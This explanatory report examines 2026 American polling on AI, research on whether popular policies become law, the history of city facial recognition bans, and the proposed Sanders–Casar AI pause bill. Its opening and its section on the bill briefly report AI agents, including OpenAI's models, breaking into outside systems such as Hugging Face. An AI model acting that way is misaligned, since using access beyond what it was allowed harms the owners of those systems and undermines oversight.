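Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into outside systems. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune, reported that by early October even leaders of companies developing frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown. The article put his disapproval rating on AI at 67 percent.

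The polls on whether AI is moving too fast cannot show how the public reacted. YouGov asked a panel in May, and the AP-NORC Center (2026) asked 2,140 different adults a different question in September, so the gap between their results is not a trend.

Repeated questions show that Americans became more worried about AI over the year, though not necessarily because of the summer's events:

- The share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27 percent, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.
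- Concern about AI's effects on the environment also grew over the year, in polling by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute that PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported.
- The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found. It had been 40 percent in 2023.
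- In the same Gallup series, 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73 percent, and 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent.

A yearly question cannot separate the effects of events in July from those in February, and the industry's warnings were not about jobs or the environment. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life is more useful here because it was asked in March and September, before and after the incidents, and the results barely differ.

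Public attention may have increased slightly, since the technology category in Gallup's open question rose from under half a percent in July to 1 percent in August. Because of rounding, the increase could be only a few people in a sample of 1,000. The news had a far more visible effect on politicians and executives than on answers to this question.

Gun policy suggests how long a larger burst of public concern can last. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55 percent of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote. By October the figure was 38 percent, Gallup found. Congress passed a gun violence law in June, when attention was highest, and the law may have contributed to the decline by making the issue seem less pressing. Campaigners for an AI pause could face the same problem if Congress passes milder AI rules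 first.

### How often state laws match majority opinion

Political scientists have studied large sets of policies to test whether popular ones become law. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies in the American states, in eight areas that included abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. With 50 states, that makes up to 1,950 comparisons.

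The researchers first needed to know what each state's residents wanted, but a national survey of 1,000 people includes only about two from Wyoming. So they pooled national surveys and estimated how opinion on each policy varied by state and by traits such as age, race, sex and education. They then used census counts to estimate opinion in a population with Wyoming's mix of people. This method gives usable figures for small states, though they come from a model rather than from counts of answers.

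State law agreed with the majority, a condition called congruence, only about half the time. Yet Lax and Phillips also found that policy responds strongly to opinion, so a state where more people want a law is more likely to have it. These findings are compatible. Suppose, hypothetically, that 55 percent of people in one state and 75 percent in another want the same law, and only the second state has passed it. Policy has followed the difference in opinion between the states, but most people in the first state still don't have the law they want.

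Lax and Phillips measured a policy's salience by its newspaper coverage. State law was more likely to agree with the majority on policies that received more coverage, probably because legislators expected voters to notice what they did. Salience was among the strongest influences on whether law matched majority opinion, together with how professional the legislature was and whether its members faced term limits.

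AI was prominent in the headlines in September 2026, but few people called it the country's most important problem. The coverage should help the majority get its way if legislators respond mainly to the risk of bad publicity. If they respond mainly to the risk of losing votes, it will help only if it lasts until voters choose candidates based on their positions on AI.

Studies of congruence also have the weaknesses of the polls they use. Lax and Phillips needed one majority position for each policy, but on AI the majority position depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, most voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but most also preferred guardrails to the ban. The lack of a pause therefore conflicts with majority opinion in the first comparison but agrees with it in the second. The lack of mandatory guardrails is a clearer failure of congruence, since most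 voters preferred guardrails in both comparisons that included them.

### Whose opinion counts in Washington

A pause on frontier AI would need national action, and the best-known study of national policy is less encouraging for majorities. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed changes to federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, who represented the affluent. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed it and whether the government adopted it within four years.

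Taken alone, the opinion of middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well. But it correlated strongly with affluent opinion, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so its apparent influence could have been that of the affluent. Gilens and Page put middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and interest groups into one statistical model to separate their effects. The effect of middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while that of affluent opinion was 0.76 and that of interest groups 0.56. An effect of 1 would mean roughly that moving from the lowest support to the highest raised a policy's chance of adoption from 0 to 100 percent.

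Critics reanalysed the same data and disputed the conclusion that ordinary citizens have almost no influence. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, and argued that it could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens when their opinions were so similar to those of the affluent. Peter Enns (2015) argued that when the two groups want nearly the same things, a government that follows one also represents the other well.

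Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found in *When Do the Rich Win?* that majorities of affluent and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 185) ≈ 0.072), so this result is compatible with an even split.

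Gilens replied that agreement between the groups produces only "democracy by coincidence", since people who get what they want because someone richer also wants it have no power of their own. He could also point to his earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), which found that when support in the two groups differed by at least 10 points, outcomes followed affluent opinion and had almost no relation to middle-income opinion. Many of the disagreements that Branham and colleagues counted were narrow, with one group just above 50 percent and the other just below, so a win on one of them is weak evidence of power.

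The critics make the stronger case about how often middle-income Americans lose, and Gilens about whether frequent agreement proves influence. The 2014 study also showed that the American system strongly favours existing law. That result matters more for an AI pause, and it does not depend on separating the rich from everyone else. The government adopted a change about 30 percent of the time when a narrow majority of the public wanted it, and only about 43 percent of the time when 80 percent did.

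### Background checks in Maine and Nevada

A majority may fail to get a law because politicians or interest groups block it, or because the majority was smaller than the polls suggested. Ballot measures help distinguish these causes because voters decide directly. In November 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on requiring background checks for gun sales between private individuals, which federal law did not cover. National polls at the time showed more than 80 percent support for checks on all gun sales.

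Maine voters rejected their measure, with 48 percent in favour. Nevada voters approved theirs by 50.4 percent to 49.6, a margin of fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million. In both states, the yes vote was at least 30 points below support in national polls, even though supporters outspent opponents.

Part of the gap between polls and votes arises because the polls were national and the votes were held in states where more people own guns. That can't explain most of it, because large majorities of gun owners also told pollsters they supported background checks. Pollsters asked about background checks in general, but voters were deciding on a specific law, and opponents could attack its details, such as whether someone would need a check to lend a rifle to a friend. The campaigns also gave voters arguments and a partisan side to take. Those still unsure had good reason to vote no, since that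 would keep existing law in place.

Polls do not always overstate the vote by 30 points. Washington State had approved a similar measure in 2014 with 59 percent, though that was still more than 20 points below the national polling figure. In Verasight's 2025 poll, 67 percent supported a pause, and a loss of 20 points would leave 47 percent. In Massachusetts, 79 percent favoured a moratorium on government use of facial recognition, which would still be a majority after a loss of 20 points but not after a loss of 30. These losses may be too large an estimate for either subject, because guns divide the parties far more, though a campaign against a pause would give Republican voters in particular a reason to change their minds.

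Nevada voters passed a measure that required the FBI to run the checks, but the FBI declined, and the state's attorney general announced that citizens could not comply with the law. Legislators passed a replacement in 2019, and it took effect in January 2020, more than three years after the vote.

### What the research predicts for each policy

Support for an AI pause is about two-thirds, which is between a narrow majority and 80 percent. Going by the 2014 study, a proposal with that much support would have somewhat more than a one-in-three chance of adoption within four years. The true chance for a pause is probably much lower, because it would stop the main work of some of the richest companies in the country, while most of the 1,779 proposals would have burdened any one industry less. Support also shrinks when people can choose guardrails instead, and few voters rank AI among their top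 concerns.

Two things could raise the odds. If company leaders who have asked for a slowdown supported a binding law, interest groups would no longer be mostly on one side. A disaster that people could see for themselves might also make them care about AI far more than the incidents of 2026 did. Even then, the same research suggests that mandatory safety standards are more likely, because more people want them and companies could accept them while continuing to build.

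A national ban on police facial recognition is unlikely, because more Americans accept police use than oppose it, existing law allows it, and police organisations would fight to keep it. Rules such as a warrant requirement have better prospects, but the issue gets so little public attention that legislators could choose not to pass them without much risk.

A city council can stop its own police from using facial recognition without asking Congress. Chris Tausanovitch and Christopher Warshaw, in *Representation in Municipal Government* (2014), found that more liberal cities tend to have more liberal policies. A ban in San Francisco or Boston may therefore match what residents want even if it conflicts with national opinion, though national polls cannot settle whether it does. Because the issue has low salience, a small, organised group has a real chance of winning a council vote, but the police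 may be able to get it reversed once the campaigners have moved on.

A policy is also much more likely to pass somewhere when many governments can adopt it. To use invented figures, if 1,000 city councils each had a 1 percent chance of banning police facial recognition, we would expect about ten bans. If Congress had a 10 percent chance of pausing frontier AI, there would probably still be no national pause. A city could stop its own departments from buying AI products, but it has no authority over a training run in another state. Some cities can therefore ban facial recognition while the public broadly accepts it, and a popular AI pause can fail, even if politicians are equally responsive to the public on both subjects.

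## Facial recognition bans passed, weakened and repealed

Between 2019 and 2021, about two dozen American cities banned their police from using facial recognition, and then new bans stopped. New Orleans and Virginia soon allowed their police to use the technology again. In 2024, voters in San Francisco, the first major city with a ban, loosened that city's limits. But in 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, had voted by almost two to one to strengthen their city's ban.

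### How many bans there are and what they cover

Roughly 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Five more followed in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023, bringing the total to about 23. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* counted only 17 partial or total bans by cities and counties in May 2022. That count came before New Orleans loosened its ban, so the two articles probably define a ban differently. The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* is closer to the higher figure, reporting in May 2021 that nearly two dozen cities and at least seven states had limited government use.

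The United States has more than 19,000 municipal governments, so 23 bans is about one for every 850. Some large cities, such as Boston and Minneapolis, have passed bans, but most American councils have never voted on one.

Some bans also don't fully prevent police from using facial recognition. The Markup (2021) examined 17 bans and found police who said they could still use the technology. A ban on a city's own software does not necessarily stop a detective from asking another police force to run the search, and officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, have done so.

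| Type of law | Examples | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City ban | San Francisco; Portland, Maine | Police and other city departments | Businesses, state and federal agencies |
| City and business ban | Portland, Oregon | City departments, and businesses in places open to the public | Private homes, face unlock on phones |
| Body-camera ban | New Hampshire, Oregon | Face matching on video from officers' cameras | Searches using other images |
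| Warrant or serious-crime rule | Montana, Maine, Maryland | Searches without a judge's approval, for minor offences, or both | Searches that meet the conditions |
| Consent rule | Illinois | Companies that scan faces without written consent | Government agencies |

Bans on facial recognition in body cameras came first. MultiState (2020), a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that in 2019 California became the third state to adopt one. California's ban was a moratorium that ended after three years. Assemblyman Phil Ting, who had worked on it with the ACLU, then proposed a bill to allow police use with conditions. Biometric Update reported that the ACLU rejected his bill and backed a rival one to ban face matching on body cameras through 2034. Neither bill passed.

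### San Francisco's ban

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved its ban on 14 May 2019 by 8 votes to 1. Two supervisors who supported it were absent, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use of public facial biometrics*. The ban exempted the airport and the port, and police could still use footage from private cameras. The ordinance also required city departments to get the board's approval before acquiring other surveillance technology.

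The evidence that residents wanted the ban was indirect. Common Dreams (2019) reported that 60 percent of the city's voters had approved a data privacy measure in November 2018, but that measure concerned how the city handles personal information in general. In March 2019, David Binder Research found that 79 percent of likely voters in the Bay Area disagreed with the government using biometric information to track people, but only about one in nine Bay Area residents lives in San Francisco. Neither the vote nor the poll was specifically about whether the city's police should be able to use facial recognition to search for a suspect.

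The evidence of organised support is much clearer. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Statement on Unanimous Vote to Advance San Francisco Surveillance Oversight Law* counted 25 civil rights and privacy organisations behind the ordinance. Before the full board debated it, the ordinance also had five cosponsors on a board of eleven, one short of a majority. When it passed, the ACLU cited the California poll in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*.

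Opponents organised too. The police officers' union emailed its supporters a form letter to send to the supervisors, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*. Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who had proposed the ordinance, received many identical copies. Stop Crime SF, a local anti-crime group, wanted a moratorium instead of a ban, so that police could use the software once it improved. Its vice president, Engardio, still called the legislation "necessary and helpful" overall in *Statement on San Francisco's Ban of Facial Recognition Technology*.

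### Proposition E

Joel Engardio later became a supervisor and signed an official argument for Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the March 2024 ballot. The measure asked voters whether to let police "use drones and install public surveillance cameras without further approval" and use other new surveillance technology "unless the Board of Supervisors disapproves".

The impartial summary in the voter pamphlet from the San Francisco Department of Elections (2024) said the new drones and cameras could include facial recognition, though the ballot question did not use the term. They could include it because the 2019 ban is in Chapter 19B of the city's administrative code, and the text of San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024) exempts police drones, and cameras approved by the police chief, from that chapter. The EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the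 measure, said the City Attorney had read it the same way. The ban still applied to everything else the police did.

Proposition E passed with 54.09 percent of the vote, 120,529 to 102,288, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. Besides its camera provisions, the measure let officers chase drivers suspected of any felony or violent misdemeanour, where the old policy had required a violent felony or an immediate danger to the public. It also required fewer written reports on the use of force, set a goal that patrol officers spend no more than 20 percent of their time on paperwork, and required community meetings before the civilian Police Commission could change police policy. Voters had to accept or reject the whole measure, even if they disliked face scanning but wanted officers to chase car thieves.

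The campaign gave such voters little reason to think about face scanning unless they read the opponents' arguments. In the pamphlet, Breed wrote about car break-ins, retail theft and paperwork, and described the cameras and drones only as modern tools. The ACLU of Northern California warned about "face scanning drones". The result is good evidence that most voters wanted fewer restrictions on the police, but only weak evidence that they wanted facial recognition back.

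It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier poll. *Recent Polling Finds Strong Majority of San Francisco Voters Opposes Expanding the SFPD's Surveillance Powers* (Tulchin and Teter, 2022) reported that 60 percent of 372 likely voters opposed giving police live access to private security cameras, and 34 percent supported it. The board still approved a version of that plan a few months later. In 2024, only 46 percent voted against Proposition E.

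Opinion may have changed in those two years, but the questions were also very different. The ACLU had commissioned the poll, which described police watching "cameras at people's homes" without giving a reason. Proposition E presented cameras in public places as part of a plan against crime.

The measure was also "well-financed," according to Mission Local (2024), which named the technology billionaire Chris Larsen as one of its top donors. Axios' *Where San Francisco's most controversial ballot measures stand* (2024) reported that moderates backed the measure and progressives opposed it. Turnout was 44 percent with a few thousand ballots left to count, compared with 61 percent in the March 2020 election. Support was strongest in wealthy areas such as Seacliff and the Marina, but Mission Local found that several disadvantaged areas also backed the measure.

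The San Francisco Chamber of Commerce's *New Polling Shows San Francisco Voters Support Financial Incentives and Tax Cuts* reports that half of voters polled before the election named crime as a major issue. But in the San Francisco Mayor's Office's *Mayor London N. Breed on the Passage of Prop E*, Breed said that crime in 2023 had been the lowest in a decade. If she was right, worry about crime helped loosen the law while crime was falling.

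Police drones have since become common. San Francisco Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026) reports 1,391 police flights in January and February 2026, up 673 percent from a year earlier, which implies about 180 flights then. These figures count only flights, so they show how much police use their new powers but not whether they have used the one that concerns facial recognition.

The ban remains in the city's code but is under pressure. *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), a critical report by the progressive news site 48 Hills, describes changes to the 2019 ordinance proposed by Supervisor Matt Dorsey. In 2026 the privacy advocate Brian Hofer told 48 Hills that his side was suing the city for violating the ban.

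### The two Portlands

In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, passed what CNN called the most sweeping facial recognition ban by any American city. The council voted unanimously, during a summer of nightly protests against the police. One ordinance barred city departments from using the technology. Another, in force from January 2021, barred businesses from using it in places open to the public and let people sue for $1,000 for each day of a violation.

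No pollster appears to have asked the city's residents about either ordinance beforehand. National polls give mixed evidence on whether the rule for businesses was the more popular of the two. Americans trust companies with facial recognition much less than they trust the police, but a small majority in Pew's 2021 survey favoured letting shops confirm a card holder's identity by face at checkout, which the ordinance forbids.

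Portland, Maine, provides the best test of opinion because residents voted on facial recognition separately from other police matters. In August 2020, the city council had voted 9 to 0 to ban city officials from using facial recognition. According to the ACLU of Maine, the council dropped the original proposal's right to sue the city, its rule against using the resulting evidence in court, and its penalties for employees who broke the law. A campaign founded by the local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America then put a stricter version on the November ballot.

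Question B in Portland, Maine, "An Act to Ban Facial Surveillance by Public Officials in Portland", would stop the city from "using or authorizing the use of any facial surveillance software" on the public (League of Women Voters of Maine, *Portland Referendums*, 2020). It would also let people sue over data that officials gathered or used illegally. Lauer reports in *Portland, Maine Voters Ban Facial Recognition by Police and Public Officials* that they could claim the greater of $100 per violation or $1,000, plus lawyers' fees. The measure did not cover businesses.

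Bangor Daily News (2020) reported that Question B won 66 percent of the vote in the final tally. The first count gave it about 65 percent, but city staff had counted in-person votes twice. The other five questions on the ballot all did worse. A $15 minimum wage received 62 percent, environmental building standards 59 percent, rent control 58 percent and an end to the cap on cannabis shops 53 percent, while a limit on short-term rentals narrowly failed.

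Five of these questions came from the same left-wing campaign, so some residents probably voted for all of them. Question B's lead over the rest suggests that it also appealed to people outside that group. The Portland Press Herald reported that the election drew a record number of absentee ballots and many progressive voters. This turnout may have raised support for all five questions.

Question B passed even though opponents of the five measures had raised nearly 14 times as much as supporters. Most of that money was probably meant to defeat the other four, since Question B threatened no business in particular. Mainebiz's *Portland referendum Question E tackles short-term rentals* reported that one of the main opposing groups formed to fight the questions on buildings, rent and short-term lets. Another, We Can't Do $22, took its name from the minimum wage question.

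If Question B had failed, the council's August ban would have stayed in force. The mayor and seven of the nine councillors opposed the measure, even though all nine had voted for that ban. A resident could likewise have voted no while favouring a ban on facial recognition, so support for a ban may have been higher than 66 percent.

That is far above the 13 to 24 percent who supported an outright ban in national industry polls. Portland is much more liberal than the country, and "facial surveillance" is the campaigners' term. The city's police also did not use the technology, so the ban took nothing away from them. A ban on a tool that officers rely on to solve murders would be a harder test of public support.

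### New Orleans and Virginia

In December 2020 the New Orleans council banned facial recognition and predictive policing software. In May 2022, homicide reports over the previous two years were 67 percent higher than over the two years before that, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2022), so part of the increase came before the ban. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the council to repeal the ban, saying that "technology is needed to solve these crimes".

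The first proposal came in February 2022, when Biometric Update reported that the police chief was pushing for a bill to allow facial recognition, X-ray vans and radar that can detect people through walls. In July the council settled on a narrower measure that let police use facial recognition to look for suspects in violent crimes, with a supervisor's approval and regular reports to the council.

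The 2022 ordinance appeared to limit facial recognition to serious crimes, but police went further in practice before any elected body voted to lift its limits. From 2023, officers received live alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned passers-by for wanted people. Anne Kirkpatrick, then the police superintendent, paused the alerts in 2025 after reporters began asking whether they complied with the ordinance. The council then considered a proposal to permit live use. No published poll appears to have measured residents' views at any of these stages.

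Virginia's 2021 law banned local police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it, which made the law closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban. It did not apply to the state police. A year later, the legislature passed a new law that let police use the software for a list of purposes, required it to be at least 98 percent accurate in tests by NIST, the federal standards agency, and prohibited tracking people in real time.

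Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* criticized the new rules as mainly "subjective guidelines that allow for broad police use". The accuracy requirement is less strict than it sounds, because NIST tests algorithms on its own sets of photographs, not on blurred stills from shop cameras.

Republicans won the governorship and the lower house in between, but a Democratic state senator, Scott Surovell, sponsored the change, so it was not simply a Republican reversal of a Democratic law. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the wider retreat to rising crime and to more lobbying by the companies that develop the software. These causes are hard to separate in Virginia because both would have led to the same result in the same year. Nobody seems to have asked Virginians the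 same question in 2021 and 2022, so any change in public opinion is undocumented.

### Rules instead of bans

Most states that have passed laws on facial recognition still let police use it. Washington State requires a warrant for live or continuous tracking, except in emergencies. Montana requires one for most facial recognition searches and allows them only for serious crimes. Maine passed a statewide law in 2021, eight months after Portland's vote. It forbids most government use but lets police request a search when they have probable cause to connect an unidentified person with a serious crime. Maryland lists the crimes for which police may search and does not accept a match as the only ground for an arrest.

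The security industry has been pleased with this record. An industry analysis in SDM, a trade magazine for security system installers, pointed out that most state legislatures had rejected bans. That is true of outright bans, but the analysis leaves out how many legislatures later passed milder restrictions.

Massachusetts legislators approved a near-total facial recognition ban in December 2020 as part of a police reform bill, but Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign it. The version he accepted requires police to get a court's permission for most searches. It falls short of the moratorium that 79 percent of voters favoured in the ACLU's 2019 poll, but it does regulate government use, which an even larger share wanted.

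Rules also attract less opposition than bans. In November 2020 Michigan voted on a measure, unrelated to facial recognition, requiring police to get a warrant before searching electronic data and communications. The law firm Knobbe Martens noted that both the Michigan State Police and the ACLU supported it and that it had no known opposition. It won more than 88 percent of the vote in a closely divided state, 22 points more than the facial recognition ban won in liberal Portland on the same day.

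Campaigners sometimes oppose mild rules, however. In 2024 California legislators rejected AB 1814, which would have barred police from arresting someone on the basis of a match alone. ACLU California Action (2024) opposed the bill because police could easily find a second reason for an arrest, and because a state law would give the technology "a legislative seal of approval". The ACLU may be right about how police would have behaved, but the bill's defeat left California with no statewide rule on a point where most Americans agreed in Pew's 2021 survey.

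The European Union has gone furthest in restricting live facial recognition. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act, such as murder and armed robbery. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use first, and a country that wants the exceptions must pass its own law.

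The European Parliament had voted in 2023 for a ban without these exceptions, but national governments insisted on adding them. Searches of recorded images remain legal under separate rules. The outcome is closer to American opinion than either side's opening position was, since Americans tend to accept searches for missing children and object to scanning everyone on the street. But institutions negotiated the compromise, and European voters never decided the question directly.

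### Limits on businesses

Illinois has restricted commercial use of facial recognition since 2008. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face or fingerprints. A company that breaks the law owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law does not cover state and local government, unlike San Francisco's ban, which applies to city agencies.

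The law was powerful because people could sue without waiting for a public official to act. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a claim that it had identified people in users' photographs without permission. Texas and Washington State have similar laws but leave enforcement mainly to their attorneys general.

Public pressure played little part in the Illinois law. Legislators passed it after a company that handled payments by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers worried about who would buy their data. In 2024, after years of complaints from businesses about enormous claims, Illinois limited damages to one payment per person instead of one for every scan, but kept the consent rule and the right to sue. People who have received settlement cheques, and lawyers who earn fees from such cases, have a direct interest in defending the law, whereas nobody gains in the same way from a ban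 on police use.

### Face scanning by immigration agents

A city's ban does not bind federal officers. Since 2025 immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and compare them with government databases, including in cities that ban their own police from using facial recognition.

Only Congress or the courts can stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, and Congress has a poor record of restricting it. Democrats introduced a bill in June 2020 to ban its use by federal law enforcement, but the bill did not pass. Tech Policy Press noted that Congress had also failed to pass milder limits on police use while states were acting. In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, who had both sponsored the 2020 bill, introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. It would ban the two main immigration enforcement agencies from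 using facial recognition and require them to delete the data they had collected. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. If it has not become law when a new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Cities have not responded with a new wave of bans either. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, wrote in April that a growing number of governments were restricting or abandoning police technologies, but the cities it names for facial recognition are San Francisco, Boston and Portland, which all acted in 2019 or 2020.

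### Majorities, organised groups or crime

Local majorities may explain some facial recognition bans, but they don't easily explain the timing. Portland, Maine, is the clearest case. Voters there approved a ban by ballot initiative, as did voters in Bellingham, Washington, in 2021. San Francisco and Portland, Oregon, are very liberal, so majorities there may have supported bans too, but nobody measured this. Cities passed about 18 bans by the end of 2020 and none in 2022 or 2023, while national support for facial recognition rose by only 6 points between 2019 and 2025. For local opinion to explain this, it would have had to change much faster in the cities than in the country as a whole.

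Organised groups working with sympathetic councils explain more of the bans. Twenty-five organisations backed San Francisco's ban, and no poll had asked residents about it. New Orleans, Virginia and Portland, Oregon, acted without a public vote, in the months when policing dominated the news. In small councils, one member's vote can decide the outcome. Biometric Update's *Red or blue, US communities want brakes on government use* reported that West Lafayette, Indiana, advanced a ban by 5 votes to 4, and that the mayor promised to veto it. Such a narrow council vote is weak evidence for the headline's claim about what communities want.

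The same explanation covers many of the reversals. By 2022 the groups that had campaigned for bans no longer set the agenda. Police chiefs and software companies pressed for change that year, and wealthy donors paid for much of the campaign for Proposition E.

Crime clearly mattered in New Orleans, and probably in Virginia and San Francisco, but bans do not seem to last only until crime becomes the leading concern. Portland, Oregon, set homicide records in 2021 and 2022, and its council does not appear to have repealed the ban. Most of the other city bans also seem to have survived. Cities also did not return to passing bans when murders fell sharply across the country in 2023.

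How easily officials could undo a ban may also have mattered. In New Orleans and Virginia, the body that passed the ban could undo it with an ordinary vote. In Portland, Maine, Question B stopped the council from changing the ban for five years without another referendum, so councillors who came under pressure during the rise in crime would have had to persuade voters first.

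## Attempts to pass an AI pause into law

As of December 2026, no country or American state appears to have passed a law pausing the training of frontier AI. The Sanders–Casar bill, the best-known attempt, was still in committee at the time of the November elections. Some states have instead required AI companies to disclose more about safety. Voters also restricted data centres through 40 local ballot measures, mostly for reasons other than the dangers of AI.

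### What the Sanders–Casar bill would stop

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the pause would generally cover AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems (fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training to adapt it), or release ones that were not yet public.

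The bill is stricter than the 2023 open letter, which asked for a halt only to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so the bill's threshold is about half that. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News. Companies could keep offering products they had already released, but a rule against modifying them might prevent updates. Unless the bill exempts safety repairs, it could stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw.

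The pause would last until the department had its staff and safety rules in place, so its length would depend partly on the president, who would nominate the department's leaders. A president could shorten the pause by filling posts quickly and having the department write lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, a company could build advanced AI only with a federal charter, according to Scripps News, and regulators could inspect its models and premises and question its employees. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit their plans before starting work on a system and get approval before releasing it.

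The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but the sponsors have changed how they define superintelligence. In the summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains to qualify, according to Common Dreams. The later definition is narrower because it excludes systems that only match human performance. The poll that found 68 percent support for the proposal came out before this change.

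The permanent ban also covers more than superintelligence. Roll Call reported that it includes systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists further criteria, including the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in July. Depending on how regulators measured these abilities, the ban could apply to systems that companies already have, which people who tell pollsters they oppose superintelligence may not expect.

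Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology for the government to destroy.

### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and a superintelligence ban (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). She wanted both at the top of the Democratic agenda from "day 1".

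The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democratic committee chairs are more likely to give it a hearing than Republican ones were. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto this one. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for AI safety laws, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while the parties share power.

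Several other federal proposals would restrict frontier AI without a general pause:

| Proposal | Status in November 2026 | Effect on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders–Casar bill | In committee | Stops it above the threshold until the new department has staff and rules |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce it | Forbids models capable of designing better versions of themselves until federal guardrails exist |
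| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, with 11 cosponsors from both parties | Allows it, with independent audits and a power to suspend a developer's work in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced, with sponsors from both parties | Allows it, if developers can shut their systems down |

The FRONTIER Act includes a limited form of pause. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model after finding that the work presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Sanders–Casar bill would require developers to stop without such a finding and wait for rules. Legislators who think a general pause goes too far can support an emergency power, but it would work only if officials recognised the danger in time.

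The Kill Switch Act is close to what voters say they want, since 86 percent told the AI Policy Institute that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. That is support for a goal, and Congress would still have to decide what counts as a reliable switch. The institute noted in the same report that researchers have treated reliable shutdown as an open problem for years.

Some new members of Congress want to go further. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, proposes banning both superintelligence and AI that designs more capable AI. William Lawrence won a House seat in the same state after calling for a pause on AI development and campaigning against local data centres. It is unclear from his victory which of those positions attracted voters, but opposition to data centres is much easier to find in polls and election results than support for a pause.

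### The rules that governments adopted instead

In 2024, 62 percent of likely voters supported California's SB 1047 in a poll that the AI Policy Institute wrote with one of the bill's critics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the same month the poll was taken. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety plan and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The companies write their own plans, and the law does not require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required.

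New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the same as the Sanders–Casar bill. Developers above it must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they may continue training while they do so.

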